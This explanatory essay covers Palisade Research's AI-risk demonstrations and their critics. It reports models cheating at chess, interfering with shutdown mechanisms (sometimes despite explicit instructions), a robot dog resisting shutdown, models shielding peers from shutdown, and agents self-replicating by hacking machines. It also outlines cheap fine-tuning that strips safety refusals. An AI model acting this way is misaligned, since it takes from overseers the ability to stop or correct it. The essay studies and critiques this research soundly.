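# Palisade Research's AI risk demonstrations for policymakers, and their critics

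## Why Palisade shows demonstrations to policymakers

Palisade Research is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that runs experiments on AI systems and shows the results to lawmakers, officials and the public. Jeffrey Ladish started it in 2023 and is its executive director. Most of the experiments involve AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. These experiments test whether agents can break into computers, deceive people or copy themselves, and whether they show shutdown resistance, which means interfering with a mechanism that is supposed to turn them off while they work. Palisade says its mission is to help people and institutions build the understanding they need "to avoid permanent disempowerment by strategic AI agents".

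Ladish came to this work from security. He helped build the information security programme at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and spent a year or two on biosecurity policy at Stanford. He also mentors in MATS, a fellowship that pairs junior AI safety researchers with senior ones, and Palisade's first papers came out of the fellowship's summer 2023 programme. In them, Ladish and his scholars cheaply removed safety fine-tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, from Meta's Llama 2. Llama 2 is an open-weight model, which means anyone may download its weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Whoever has a model's weights can run the model and alter it.

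A demonstration, or demo, is a staged showing of an AI system doing something, meant to inform or persuade an audience. An evaluation measures how well or how often a model does something under stated conditions. A typical result is a refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. An existence proof shows that a behaviour can occur under some conditions, but not how often or why it occurs elsewhere.

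One experiment can provide a demonstration, an existence proof and an evaluation. In May 2026 Palisade Research published a study in which agents broke into vulnerable computers on a network and set up working copies of a model there. A recording of one run, played to a congressional staffer, is a demonstration. A single successful run is an existence proof, and the share of attempts that succeeded is an evaluation result. *RepliBench*, a suite of tests for the same ability, is mainly an evaluation. It splits replication into 86 tasks, from obtaining resources to staying on a machine for a long time. The five leading models tested succeeded at many of the components but posed no credible threat of self-replication. That result is more informative than a recording but much harder to show to policymakers.

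### Ladish's argument

In April 2024 Ladish explained why he makes demos to Daniel Filan, in *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. His reasons lie scattered through a long conversation. Put in order, they go like this:

1. Officials and the public do not know basic facts about AI that researchers take for granted.
2. Abstract talk of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, loses them.
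3. Watching a current system act gives their intuitions some ground.
4. Comparing one generation of models with the next shows the direction of travel.
5. People who understand all this will govern AI better.

The gap in policymakers' knowledge is the best-supported reason, though the evidence is anecdotal. Ladish expected policymakers not to know that anyone with a model's weights can remove its safeguards, but was still surprised by how right he was. He also said that plenty of technically savvy congressional staffers already knew, and that they could take the work and explain it to others. Demonstrations can't show some of what he most wants people to know, such as companies' plans. He thought most people had no idea that several companies had five-year plans to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant systems able to replace most human workers.

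Abstract arguments plausibly lose people, but Ladish said that some of the basic risks are "pretty intuitive" and that the trouble is that eminent researchers contradict each other about them. Yann LeCun dismisses the existential risk, while Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio think it is severe, so a layperson has to judge between sophisticated arguments. A demo doesn't help much with that, because the researchers disagree about future systems.

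Ladish wants viewers to see what a system does well and badly, and then to ask what it would mean if the system became ten times as good. Palisade's later test briefings suggest that demonstrations work only when viewers can judge what they are watching. Staff gave small groups a simple cipher to think about, then showed them DeepSeek R1, a model whose reasoning is visible, trying hypotheses until it cracked the cipher, usually faster than they had. People who had insisted that AI cannot really think stopped raising the objection. An earlier version with a graduate-level mathematics problem had much less effect because the audience could follow neither the problem nor the solution. Even with the cipher, staff suspected that many participants would still have said, if asked, that AI can't be creative. The briefings had no comparison group that heard only an explanation, so it is hard to know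 how much watching the model contributed.

Viewers can also read too much into a demonstration. The evaluation group METR had GPT-4 try to persuade a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep bots out. The worker jokingly asked whether this was an AI, and the model replied that it was a person with impaired vision. Ladish recalled that people "freaked out". In his own, less alarmed reading, the researchers had directed the model to get the task done, and the episode showed how good such models are at inventing plausible reasons.

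Filan also asked Ladish whether Palisade has much to add for someone who just uses Claude or ChatGPT a fair amount. "At some level, no," Ladish answered, and he said he tells people to do that. He justifies staged demos by pointing to scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it browse, fill in forms or make calls. Someone at a chat window can role-play a phone scam with a model, but they won't see what happens when the same model has a cloned voice and a number to dial. A few months later, in July 2024, Palisade announced part of such a system, a program named Ursula that takes a person's name, searches the web for recordings of them and trains a fake voice on the clips. FoxVox, a browser extension from the same month, uses GPT-4 to alter the web pages a person is reading so that they can experience what a hidden slant is like.

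Because demos show current capabilities, they can reinforce a tendency Ladish complained about when he said people are "really anchored on the current capabilities". An official who watches a voice-cloning scam may well conclude that AI risk means fraud. Ladish noted the same problem in debates about open-weight models, where people focus on misuse because it is easy to picture and leave out AGI, which he considers the most important part.

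His remedy is to compare generations of models. He wanted to run GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with the same kind of scaffolding and show people "what the slope looks like". The self-replication study is a good example of this method. According to Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026), the study covered OpenAI models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 and Anthropic models from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6. The Decoder reported in *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* that success rose from 6 to 81 per cent in a year. The increase is startling, and policymakers should probably see it.

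The graph alone does not establish the forecast, though. The agents attacked machines with four known classes of flaw, so the trend measures how fast models improved against machines like those, not how they would fare on well-defended networks. The Claude and GPT models copied the weights of Qwen, an open-weight model, rather than their own, which their makers do not publish. Results also varied widely between companies. Opus 4.6 reached the 81 per cent, while GPT-5.4 reached 33 per cent, no better than a small Qwen model running on a single chip. Experts who accepted the result also disagreed with Palisade about what to fear. Those who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried less about a model getting out of control than about criminals using agents to automate existing hacking techniques.

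Ladish called the last step, from understanding to better decisions, "a hope", and it is the step that demos support least. An official can know exactly what a system does and still not know how much risk to accept. Palisade also has a view about which decisions are better. Its early recruitment page, *About Palisade*, lists "to slow potentially dangerous research" among its aims. In the interview, Ladish said that a government that shared his beliefs would make the leading developers work more like a nuclear weapons project than a tech company, because AGI might be ten years away or two, and even a 10 per cent chance of two years would justify drastic action. That is an argument about acting under uncertainty. A demo might make the 10 per cent figure feel less outlandish, but it gives no grounds for choosing 10 per cent over 1 or 50.

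Ladish wants to talk people through scenarios of AI takeover while they can also see what present systems do. In the conversation he describes, he first admits that current systems obviously cannot seize power, then discusses which abilities they would still need. He expects this combination to inform people better than scenarios alone would. He does not make the stronger claim that demos are more effective than arguments, which would be hard to defend. One could test his expectation by briefing some officials with the demo and others without it.

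### Balloons and greeting cards

In one harmless example Ladish gives, one of his MATS scholars built a system that could hire people through TaskRabbit. It used, among other tools, a browser extension that lets GPT-4 click through websites and fill in forms. The system hired one worker to fill balloons and another to buy greeting cards that said "congratulations", and each delivered the items to an address as asked.

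The demonstration shows viewers that a program with no body can make things happen in the physical world by paying people, who need not know what the errand is for. GPT-4 could also work out the forms on the TaskRabbit site without anyone writing separate code for each one. Ladish suspected that GPT-3.5 would have been far worse at this, but said Palisade ought to check.

But two errands are too few to estimate a success rate. The system also needed a lot of scaffolding specific to TaskRabbit, so a viewer cannot tell how much of the apparent cleverness came from the model. Ladish replies that later models will be able to do the same things with hardly any scaffolding. His argument has some force, but it is again a forecast.

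The balloon errand tested only part of what Ladish wanted to find out, which was whether a model without safeguards could break a dangerous job into innocent-looking tasks and have GPT-4 hire people for each one. He imagined a courier delivering a flash drive without knowing that it carried malware. The errand shows that this step could work, since the courier's task would look just as innocent. It does not show that a model could plan the whole job or that the steps would work together. Palisade demonstrated another step in September 2025 with a USB device that puts an AI agent on a computer, where the agent explores, takes data and spreads to other machines without human help.

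Ladish openly questioned whether the whole chain would matter. He thought that with six months and five engineers he could build a system that got TaskRabbit workers to make a bomb, but the same engineers could make a much better bomb themselves.

### Observing and drawing red lines

Filan suggested that demos belong to the step of "just observe, figure out what's happening", and Ladish agreed. Ladish wants that step followed by forecasts of which capabilities will arrive when, and then by red lines, points at which the government requires developers to stop or to work very differently. As an example, he said developers have gone too far if AI systems can do the research for their own successors with no humans involved and each successor is more than twice as good. He did not claim to know where the other lines belong. He wanted the best researchers, including LeCun, to debate that in a room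 together, in terms outsiders could follow. He said he would argue there that it was already time to do things differently.

A demo can help convince people that they need a red line, but setting one requires an evaluation that can determine whether a given system has crossed it. Ladish wanted evaluations to test not only capability but also how well researchers understand a system, since a model might behave well while plotting. A demo of bad behaviour likewise reveals little about motive. Palisade Research acknowledged this in its December 2025 fundraising post, where it described most current research on model behaviour, its own field, as producing existence proofs that show too little about when and why models act as they do.

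Ladish calls his broader goal legibility. Many companies and countries are building AI quickly, so they will have to coordinate, and he doubts that they can while only AI researchers understand the risks. He wanted people in the media and people who work on farms to be able to follow the argument and speak for themselves. He also wanted an emergency brake ready before anyone reached a red line. A real hacking incident at OpenAI, not a demo, prompted two members of Congress to propose an "AI Kill Switch Act" in July 2026, as TechSpot reported in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill* (2026).

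### How the practice has changed

One employee who joined in late 2024 has said that Palisade initially focused on "scary demos" and cyber evaluations, and later became more selective about what it shows. The demos remained central for some time. "We build demonstrations of AI risks for policymakers and the public," said the head of research, Dmitrii Volkov (2025), in *High Integrity Research Practices at Palisade*, a talk about making such work withstand scrutiny in the Senate. An outside service records every exchange with a model so that nobody can edit it afterwards, and the team can trace any percentage in a chart back to the runs behind it. These practices protect an audience against invented or misreported results, but they don't show whether the set-up resembles anything outside the laboratory.

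By the time of the December 2025 post, Palisade's work had expanded well beyond demos. Dave Kasten, a former management consultant for defence and national security agencies, now led a full-time presence in Washington, which Palisade had previously visited only occasionally. Staff had briefed dozens of policymakers over the year, including members of Congress and executive branch officials. Much of what they explained was other people's research, such as METR's trend lines for the length of tasks AI systems can complete and the written reasoning of models that Apollo Research had tested for scheming. They also helped Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at another organisation, prepare a presentation for a member of Congress. According to the post, policymakers got substantial value from these explanations. If so, a well-explained graph can achieve much of what Ladish had wanted from demos. Palisade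 also promised in the post to help draft policy proposals, which goes further than informing people.

Palisade tests its explanations on small groups. In 2025 staff held some 65 paid sessions, many of them with college students or people from survey websites, and rewrote the material wherever participants got confused. They wanted to find out which beliefs get in the way of understanding and then make videos that address them. Petr Lebedev, formerly a writer and director at the science channel Veritasium, runs the video team, which had 800,000 Instagram views in roughly its first month and opened a YouTube channel in February 2026. Ladish has also sought wide audiences in other ways. In TMZ's *A.I. Expert Jeffrey Ladish Compares Rogue Bots to 'Jurassic Park' Raptors* (September 2026), he likened rogue AI agents to the film's velociraptors. The comparison is memorable, but it draws on fiction,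 whereas he had argued for demos on the grounds that people should look at real systems.

The post announced two main lines of research for 2026: what drives and motivates AI systems, and what strategic capabilities they have. The next major focus within the second was self-replication. Palisade chose it partly because a model that can spread by itself is much harder to shut down, and partly because officials found the risk "concrete and legible" and had shown interest. Officials therefore had some influence on the choice of experiment. The study that followed five months later is well suited to a briefing. In one test run, a small open-weight model spread from the United States to Canada, Finland and India, taking about 50 minutes per hop and leaving a working copy in each country.

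Palisade's website listed eighteen people in early 2026. In December 2025, Palisade told donors it had about seven months of money left. It also had a pledge from the Survival and Flourishing Fund to match up to $1,133,000 in donations. Under this kind of pledge, the fund pays only as outside donations come in. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes such pledges as new in 2025. Eli Tyre, Palisade's head of strategy, also supports grantmaking at the fund, according to his staff biography.

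## Removing safety training from open-weight models

Before Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, it trained the chat versions to refuse harmful requests. It hired more than 350 people for the first stage of that training alone, and testers spent months trying to provoke bad answers. Ladish and his MATS scholars wanted to know whether someone with the weights could undo this training cheaply. He told Filan that most people probably thought it was possible, but that nobody had tested it.

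Refusals are the last safeguard an open-weight model has. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can also screen what users type and what the model replies, but anyone who downloads the weights runs the model without those filters.

### BadLlama

In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues altered the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat and compared it with the original. They also tested WizardLM-uncensored, a Llama 2 derivative that other developers had published without guardrails.

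The first test used AdvBench, an existing set of 520 harmful instructions. The original model refused 99.03 per cent of them and BadLlama refused 2.11 per cent, or 11 prompts. BadLlama refused none when given three attempts at each prompt. WizardLM-uncensored refused about 13 per cent on a single attempt.

The researchers thought AdvBench was a poor benchmark because it left out many large-scale harms and 24 of its prompts were slight variations on how to build a bomb. They wrote their own set, RefusalBench, with 783 prompts in seven categories: weapons, cybercrime, harassment, hate speech, homicide, other illicit activities and misinformation. BadLlama complied with about 99.5 per cent of the prompts in most categories and about 90 per cent of those asking for hate speech. The original model refused almost all of them. On eight standard tests of general ability, BadLlama did slightly worse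 than the original on most and slightly better on one.

On AdvBench the team identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", so rambling or useless answers counted as compliance. Grading on RefusalBench was more careful. Three contractors judged each answer without knowing which model had produced it, and they disagreed in only 3 per cent of cases. But GPT-4 wrote most of the prompts, about ten from each human example, so the 783 prompts cover only about eighty separate ideas.

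The evidence on usefulness is much weaker. A single person scored each answer as unhelpful, moderately helpful or very helpful, and BadLlama's averages fell between moderately and very helpful. One rater can tell whether a harassing message is nasty, but is unlikely to know whether instructions for weapons, hacking and fraud would all work.

Gade and colleagues withheld the altered weights, training data and method because they feared misuse, so others could not repeat the experiment exactly. But other work supports the main finding. Filan had seen at least three papers from October 2023 that did basically the same thing.

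Removing the safeguards from the 13B model cost less than $200. Meta had used 368,640 hours of processor time to train that model, which at $1.50 an hour comes to roughly $553,000, or more than 2,700 times as much. The ratio shows how much an attacker saves by starting from Meta's work. It is a poorer measure of how much cheaper safeguards are to remove than to add, because most of the $553,000 had nothing to do with safety. That comparison would require the cost of Meta's safety training, which the paper doesn't give.

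Ladish explained the low price by saying that safety training teaches a model when to decline but doesn't remove what it knows. Filan was puzzled that Meta had to work so hard to instil refusal if it is such a shallow habit. Ladish guessed that the training has to cover the endless ways people can make harmful requests, but he admitted that he had no good account of the mechanism. He concluded from the result that fine-tuning probably won't be enough to align an AGI.

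### Cheaper removal and attempts at sturdier safeguards

A companion paper, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023), extended the result to the largest Llama 2 model, again for less than $200. The altered model refused 5 of the 783 RefusalBench prompts, while the original refused 744. By July 2024, according to *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024), the cost had fallen to under $0.50 for the 8B version of Llama 3 and under $2.50 for the 70B version, and the work took minutes. Other people were doing the same without Palisade's help. According to Volkov, a high-quality Llama 3 70B without safeguards took 20 days to appear in public.

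Researchers have since proposed dozens of defences meant to survive this kind of tampering, and most have failed. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways, including five models that other researchers had hardened against tampering. They scored answers from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing the answers were. Every model reached at least 0.74 under its most effective attack while losing no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test. That limit makes the measure better than a refusal rate alone, because without it some altered models looked dangerous but may have been too damaged to help anyone.

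People who develop defences tend to overrate them. In a survey of the field, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) found frequent reports of models that withstood thousands of steps of hostile retraining. When other researchers attacked the models, the best defences lasted several hundred steps. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues argue that enough retraining will defeat any safeguard, so a defence can only make removing it more laborious.

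A more promising idea is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered material related to biological threats out of the training data for a set of small models. The models withstood thousands of steps of retraining, far more than usual. But as Casper and colleagues point out, that much retraining may still take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and a model that never learned a subject can answer questions about it when a user supplies a textbook. Filtering also seems to work for whole fields of science, such as virology, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity, so it would not have stopped BadLlama from writing hate speech.

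Gade and colleagues urged developers to test, before releasing a model's weights, what happens when someone retrains it. Three years later, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developers had reported such tests. This is a poor response to a finding that is well confirmed and cheap to reproduce.

### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a company's model weights can run the model without the company's filters and train away its refusals, just as anyone can with published weights. This is why model-weight security became part of Ladish's message. He had worked on the problem at Anthropic, and BadLlama gave him a simple way to explain why outsiders should care.

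Ladish also worried that, in the longer term, a rival could steal a company's very capable system and remove the controls that kept it safe but slowed it down. The rival would presumably be behind in the race, and removing the controls would be a quick way to catch up. He doubted that fine-tuning would make such a system safe to begin with, but thought a rival could remove other kinds of safeguard.

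Weights are also unusually convenient to steal, because a stolen model works almost at once. China stole plans for the F-35 fighter, he said, but could not simply build the aircraft from them, because that takes a great deal of unwritten know-how.

Ladish gave a talk entitled "AI companies are not on track to secure model weights" and made the same case to Filan in April 2024. He relied on a scale from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, in which each level describes the attackers a company can keep out. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out the scale in full that year in the report *Securing AI Model Weights*.

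| Security level | Attackers the company can withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Some opportunistic attackers |
| 3 | Most criminals, including organised ransomware gangs |
| 4 | Most state hackers, but not the most capable states when they make the company a priority |
| 5 | The most capable states, even when they make the company a priority |

He placed the leading companies between levels 2 and 3, and thought they could reach level 3 that year. For comparison, he cited Lapsus$, a criminal group that had broken into Nvidia and Microsoft and that he said was much less capable than most states.

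He was pessimistic more because of incentives than negligence. Strict security makes research slow and unpleasant, and top researchers, who can choose where they work, don't want to move to a guarded site in the desert. A theft would hurt OpenAI, but he thought the company would survive it and train the next model, so it has stronger reasons to ship products than to protect the weights. The company would bear little of the harm from a theft, much of which would fall on society. According to a summary of the talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, level 5 could take five years of research and would probably need government help.

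The companies' security does not seem to have improved much since. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level 3, which is less than one level's progress in more than two and a half years. The comparison is rough because Ladish relied on conversations and the newspaper on unnamed sources. The scale also measures defences against attackers who keep improving, so a company must strengthen its defences just to stay at the same level. Still, both estimates imply that the companies are vulnerable to skilled state hackers, which was Ladish's main claim.

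There has been more progress in planning. A first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* now sets out requirements for level 5, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach it. Even reaching level 5 would leave a gap that Ladish noticed in 2024. He thought source code might matter more than weights, because a thief could use it to build the next model, and it is harder to protect because the files are small and many employees need them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the framework to this sort of know-how, some of which can leak in a brief conversation, and identifies 44 ways to attack it.

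### What the altered model adds

A model can answer every harmful request and still tell its user nothing new. In one sample that Gade and colleagues published, they asked BadLlama for a scam email requesting $10,000. It wrote a version of a common scam, in which a bank manager says a rich client has died and left an unclaimed deposit. Volkov acknowledged in the 2024 paper that a success score of this kind measures attempts to reply, and that a model could get a high score by producing gibberish.

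Critics therefore ask about marginal risk, the harm people could do with a model beyond what they could already do with search engines, books and other tools. Mark Zuckerberg made the same objection in the Senate in 2023, when the technology critic Tristan Harris described a result much like BadLlama.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the objection into a method for assessing misuse risk. An analyst should first establish who would misuse the model and how, how serious that threat already is, and what defences exist. The analyst can then ask what risk open models add, how easily defenders could adapt, and which assumptions the answer depends on. The group checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six left out at least one of these steps. They noted that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but doesn't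 by itself establish an added risk.

BadLlama was not among the seven, but it would have fared badly. It names kinds of misuse and shows that the model complies with such requests more readily than WizardLM-uncensored, which attackers could already download. But it never compares the model with a search engine or any other tool that isn't a language model. The method doesn't always favour open models. Kapoor and colleagues found little added risk from automated searches for software flaws, but considerable added risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent. Open image models had made these images much easier to produce, and users could easily get round the guardrails.

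Two biology trials have since compared people who had AI models with people who had only the internet, and their results suggest different conclusions.

- Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt tasks that model the making of a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The AI group did tend to get further through the intermediate steps. Pooling the tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold improvement, but the plausible range ran from a decline to more than a doubling. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.
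- Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, set 57 novices problems to solve on a computer. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores existed.

The models appear to have helped a lot with knowledge and much less with handling cells and equipment. If so, the search-engine objection is weaker than it was in 2023 for desk work. It still applies to tasks where the hard part is physical.

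Neither trial settles what removing safeguards adds, because both used commercial models from mid-2025 rather than altered open-weight ones. Zhang and colleagues also report that about 90 per cent of participants had little trouble getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. That complicates the case against open weights, because if the safeguards on closed models let so much through, removing them from an open model changes less than the refusal rates suggest. But Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only 6 to 12 months, so people can probably now download models about as capable as those in the trials. Someone should repeat the trials with an altered open-weight model.

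Ladish conceded to Filan that there is basically no difference between finding something on Google in five seconds and getting it from Llama in two. He thinks the main bottleneck for bioterrorism is a shortage of capable people who want to kill on a large scale. He expects clearer effects in hacking, because ransomware gangs already have the motive and hacking consists almost entirely of knowledge. Lermen and colleagues also conceded that the models of the time had limited potential for misuse.

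He complained that the comparison, like the wider debate on open weights, covers only present misuse. He called the paper by Kapoor and colleagues "great" but objected that they never consider whether releasing ever stronger weights will eventually let someone build AGI on top of them. He is right about the omission, and they explicitly set aside "speculative AI takeover scenarios" in a footnote. But he acknowledged that his own scenario doesn't explain why the leading companies, with better models and more computing power, wouldn't have built AGI first.

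BadLlama supports the claim that if an open-weight model ever becomes capable of serious harm, training it to refuse will not contain it, and nobody can recall it. That seems to me beyond reasonable dispute after three years of follow-up work, but showing that a model is or will be that capable requires a different kind of evidence. The claim also doesn't determine which policy is right. Anthropic agrees that open weights are hard to guard and impossible to withdraw, but it opposes banning American businesses from using them because, it argues, the people likely to misuse the models are not legitimate businesses.

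## The chess and shutdown experiments and the charge of sensationalism

Two experiments made Palisade widely known in 2025. In one, AI models cheated at chess, and in the other, they resisted being shut down. Unlike BadLlama, these models were tested as their makers had released them, and Palisade did not ask them to break any rules. That made the results more surprising, and people have argued ever since about what they mean.

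### Cheating at chess

In February 2025 Palisade Research published a study in which it told AI models to beat Stockfish, a chess engine that plays far better than they do. The models had access to the files that ran the game. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, reasoning models that work through a problem in writing before they act, sometimes tampered with the game unprompted. The ordinary language models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

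Palisade later tested o3, a newer OpenAI model, and found a larger effect. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a UK AI Security Institute critique of this kind of research, reports that o3 tried to rewrite the board position in 74 per cent of games and R1 in 8 per cent.

Researchers call this specification gaming, meeting the wording of a goal in a way its author did not want. Palisade's staff had expected some of it, since the models had the opportunity and no other way to win, but they could not predict which models would cheat. The size of the differences between models is probably the study's most useful finding.

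### The shutdown tests

In May 2025 Palisade gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI basic maths problems. After the third, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next one, which would prevent it from finishing. Palisade ran the test with and without a sentence asking the model to allow the shutdown. The table shows how many runs out of 100 ended in interference with the shutdown, as reported by TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts* (2025).

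| Model | Told to allow the shutdown | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| codex-mini | 12 | 30 |
| o3 | 7 | 79 |
| o4-mini | 1 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 3 |

Only the runs with the instruction test obedience, and o3 disobeyed in 7 of them. In the runs without it, o3 interfered 79 times, but this wasn't disobedience, because o3 had a job to finish, a warning, and no guidance about which mattered more. The result still matters because few users would think to give such guidance. Grok 3 and the two Claude 4 models that Palisade tested never interfered in either condition.

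Palisade suspected that the cause was reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which developers reward a model for solving maths and coding problems. This training may reward a model more for getting round obstacles than for following instructions exactly.

In July Palisade published a longer account with more than a hundred variations of the experiment. Clearer wording generally made interference less common, but codex-mini still interfered in 47 per cent of runs when told to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task". That figure is not comparable with the 12 in the table, because Palisade had also moved the instruction into the system prompt, where a developer puts standing instructions. OpenAI trains its models to rank the system prompt above a user's requests, yet moving the instruction there made interference more common, for reasons Palisade could not explain.

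Other variations tested whether the models were protecting themselves. When the instruction referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself", o3 interfered less but the other models did not. When Palisade warned the models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again, every model tested interfered more. Palisade cautioned that this scenario was especially unrealistic and that the models had probably recognised it as fiction.

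A paper followed in September, with 1,000 runs per condition. In one condition, o4-mini resisted shutdown in 23.4 per cent of runs, even though the system prompt told it to allow the shutdown whether or not it had finished.

In February 2026, Palisade Research's *Technical Report* described a robot version of the shutdown experiments. A language model steered a robot dog on patrol around a room with a large red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN". After seeing a person press the button, the model took steps to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. In simulation, an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown lowered the rate but did not bring it to zero. Three out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so most of the evidence comes from the simulation, and the physical trials mainly make the result easier to picture.

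### Conflicting instructions

Commenters quickly objected that Palisade had given the models two incompatible orders. A model told both to finish its problems and to allow a shutdown might keep working simply because it was following the first order. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, also published in July 2025, tested this objection. The company's interpretability team, which studies how models arrive at their outputs, rebuilt Palisade's environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of several versions. The team counted a run as compliant only if the model responded to the warning by immediately asking for the next problem.

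- With no instruction about shutdown, Gemini complied in 7 per cent of runs.
- When told in advance that it must comply with a shutdown message, it did so in 84 per cent.
- When told that this took precedence over everything else, it complied in every run.
- It still complied in every run when also told that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model.
- When the shutdown came only after it had submitted its answers, it again complied in every run.

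The 7 per cent is far worse than Palisade's result for the same model mostly because the two groups used different measures. Palisade counted only successful interference, while DeepMind counted a run as a failure even if Gemini looked around the file system and then complied.

The clearer instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini in more than 500 runs. In 89 per cent of the runs where Gemini was told to comply and did not, its written reasoning showed uncertainty about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. Google DeepMind concluded that the environment shows a risk of accidental harm from unclear orders and gives little evidence of a drive to survive.

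Palisade answered the objection with its July experiments, in which clearer wording did not end the interference. This seems at first to contradict DeepMind's results, but the DeepMind team tried Palisade's wordings in its own environment and found them less effective than its own. An outside replication supports both sets of results. In a one-week project published by BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, a participant used Palisade's public code to run o4-mini 100 times and saw interference in about 15 per cent of runs. With DeepMind's wording, the rate fell to zero.

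The behaviour is real, and the right sentence can stop it, at least in this environment. That doesn't show that Palisade's instructions were ambiguous in the ordinary sense, because a person told to let the computer shut down even if the work is unfinished would know what to do. One commenter on DeepMind's post compared the behaviour to hiding your pen during a quiz after being told to let someone take it. One of the researchers answered that an escape room was a better comparison, because the problems were trivially easy and the warning was sudden and dramatic, so a player might well take it for part of the game. That explanation is plausible for Gemini, whose reasoning the team could read, but it is more of a guess for o3, because OpenAI does not show outsiders that model's full reasoning.

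DeepMind's result counts heavily against a strong survival drive in these models, but Palisade had not relied on that explanation. It first hypothesized that the behavior came from training that rewards finishing the task, and its staff later said they mostly did not find a survival drive a good explanation. The two groups disagree more about how worrying the behavior is than about its cause.

Another commenter argued that DeepMind had not addressed the main worry. A capable system will find a reason to avoid shutdown whatever its goal is, because almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody turns the system off. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence. An explicit order may outweigh that reason in one case, but nobody can write an order against every harmful shortcut in advance. The DeepMind researcher replied that it matters where the goal comes from. If a model takes its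 goals from the prompt, people can restrain it by writing better prompts, and he was much more afraid of models that carry their own goals from one task to the next. The commenter thought that a model that worked out the same reasons afresh in every task would be about as dangerous. The results on the maths problems can't settle this, because both views predict them.

Tests on newer models have reopened the question of how much prompt wording matters. In April, Fortune (2026) reported on experiments at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which models protected other models from shutdown. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, disabled the shutdown mechanism for a model it had previously dealt with on friendly terms. Google DeepMind researchers had found that scheming to avoid shutdown fell almost to nothing when prompts did not stress the importance of the goal, and that businesses hardly ever write prompts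 that do. Dawn Song, whose team ran the experiments, said its prompts contained no such language. If that holds up, prompt wording of this kind can't explain all of these results, though the experiments don't show how often models would do the same in ordinary use.

### Anecdotes and missing controls

Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and her keepers took it for a new compound word. Excitement lasted until Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been cueing the signs without knowing it. Summerfield and colleagues argue that AI researchers likewise rely on striking episodes, leave out control conditions, lack a clear theory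 of what would count as scheming, and describe models in terms meant for human minds.

One of the critics' main examples is the TaskRabbit story about GPT-4, which Ladish thought people had read too much into. They point out that the researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model, details that retellings usually leave out.

The complaint about anecdotes applies less well to Palisade's two experiments, because Palisade reported rates over many runs and outsiders have reproduced the shutdown result. Volkov used the chess study to explain how his team guards against selective reporting. In addition to the independent log of every exchange, a language model and a person both score the runs, and the team leaves out of the paper any figure whose data are not in the project's shared files. He said that someone who attacked one of Palisade's studies in a viral thread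 withdrew the claim after seeing the data. Palisade also published the transcripts and code of the shutdown runs, so readers can check the unremarkable runs as well as the dramatic ones.

Good records can't show that a measure means what its name suggests, however, and the critique finds a real fault in the chess study's definition of a "hack". Palisade included unexpected moves, on the grounds that a model making one deliberately "may be trying to confuse the engine", but the model may also just be playing badly. Summerfield and colleagues accept the claim about o3, which rewrote the board in most games. They are less persuaded by the word "often" for R1, which is a strange way to describe 8 per cent.

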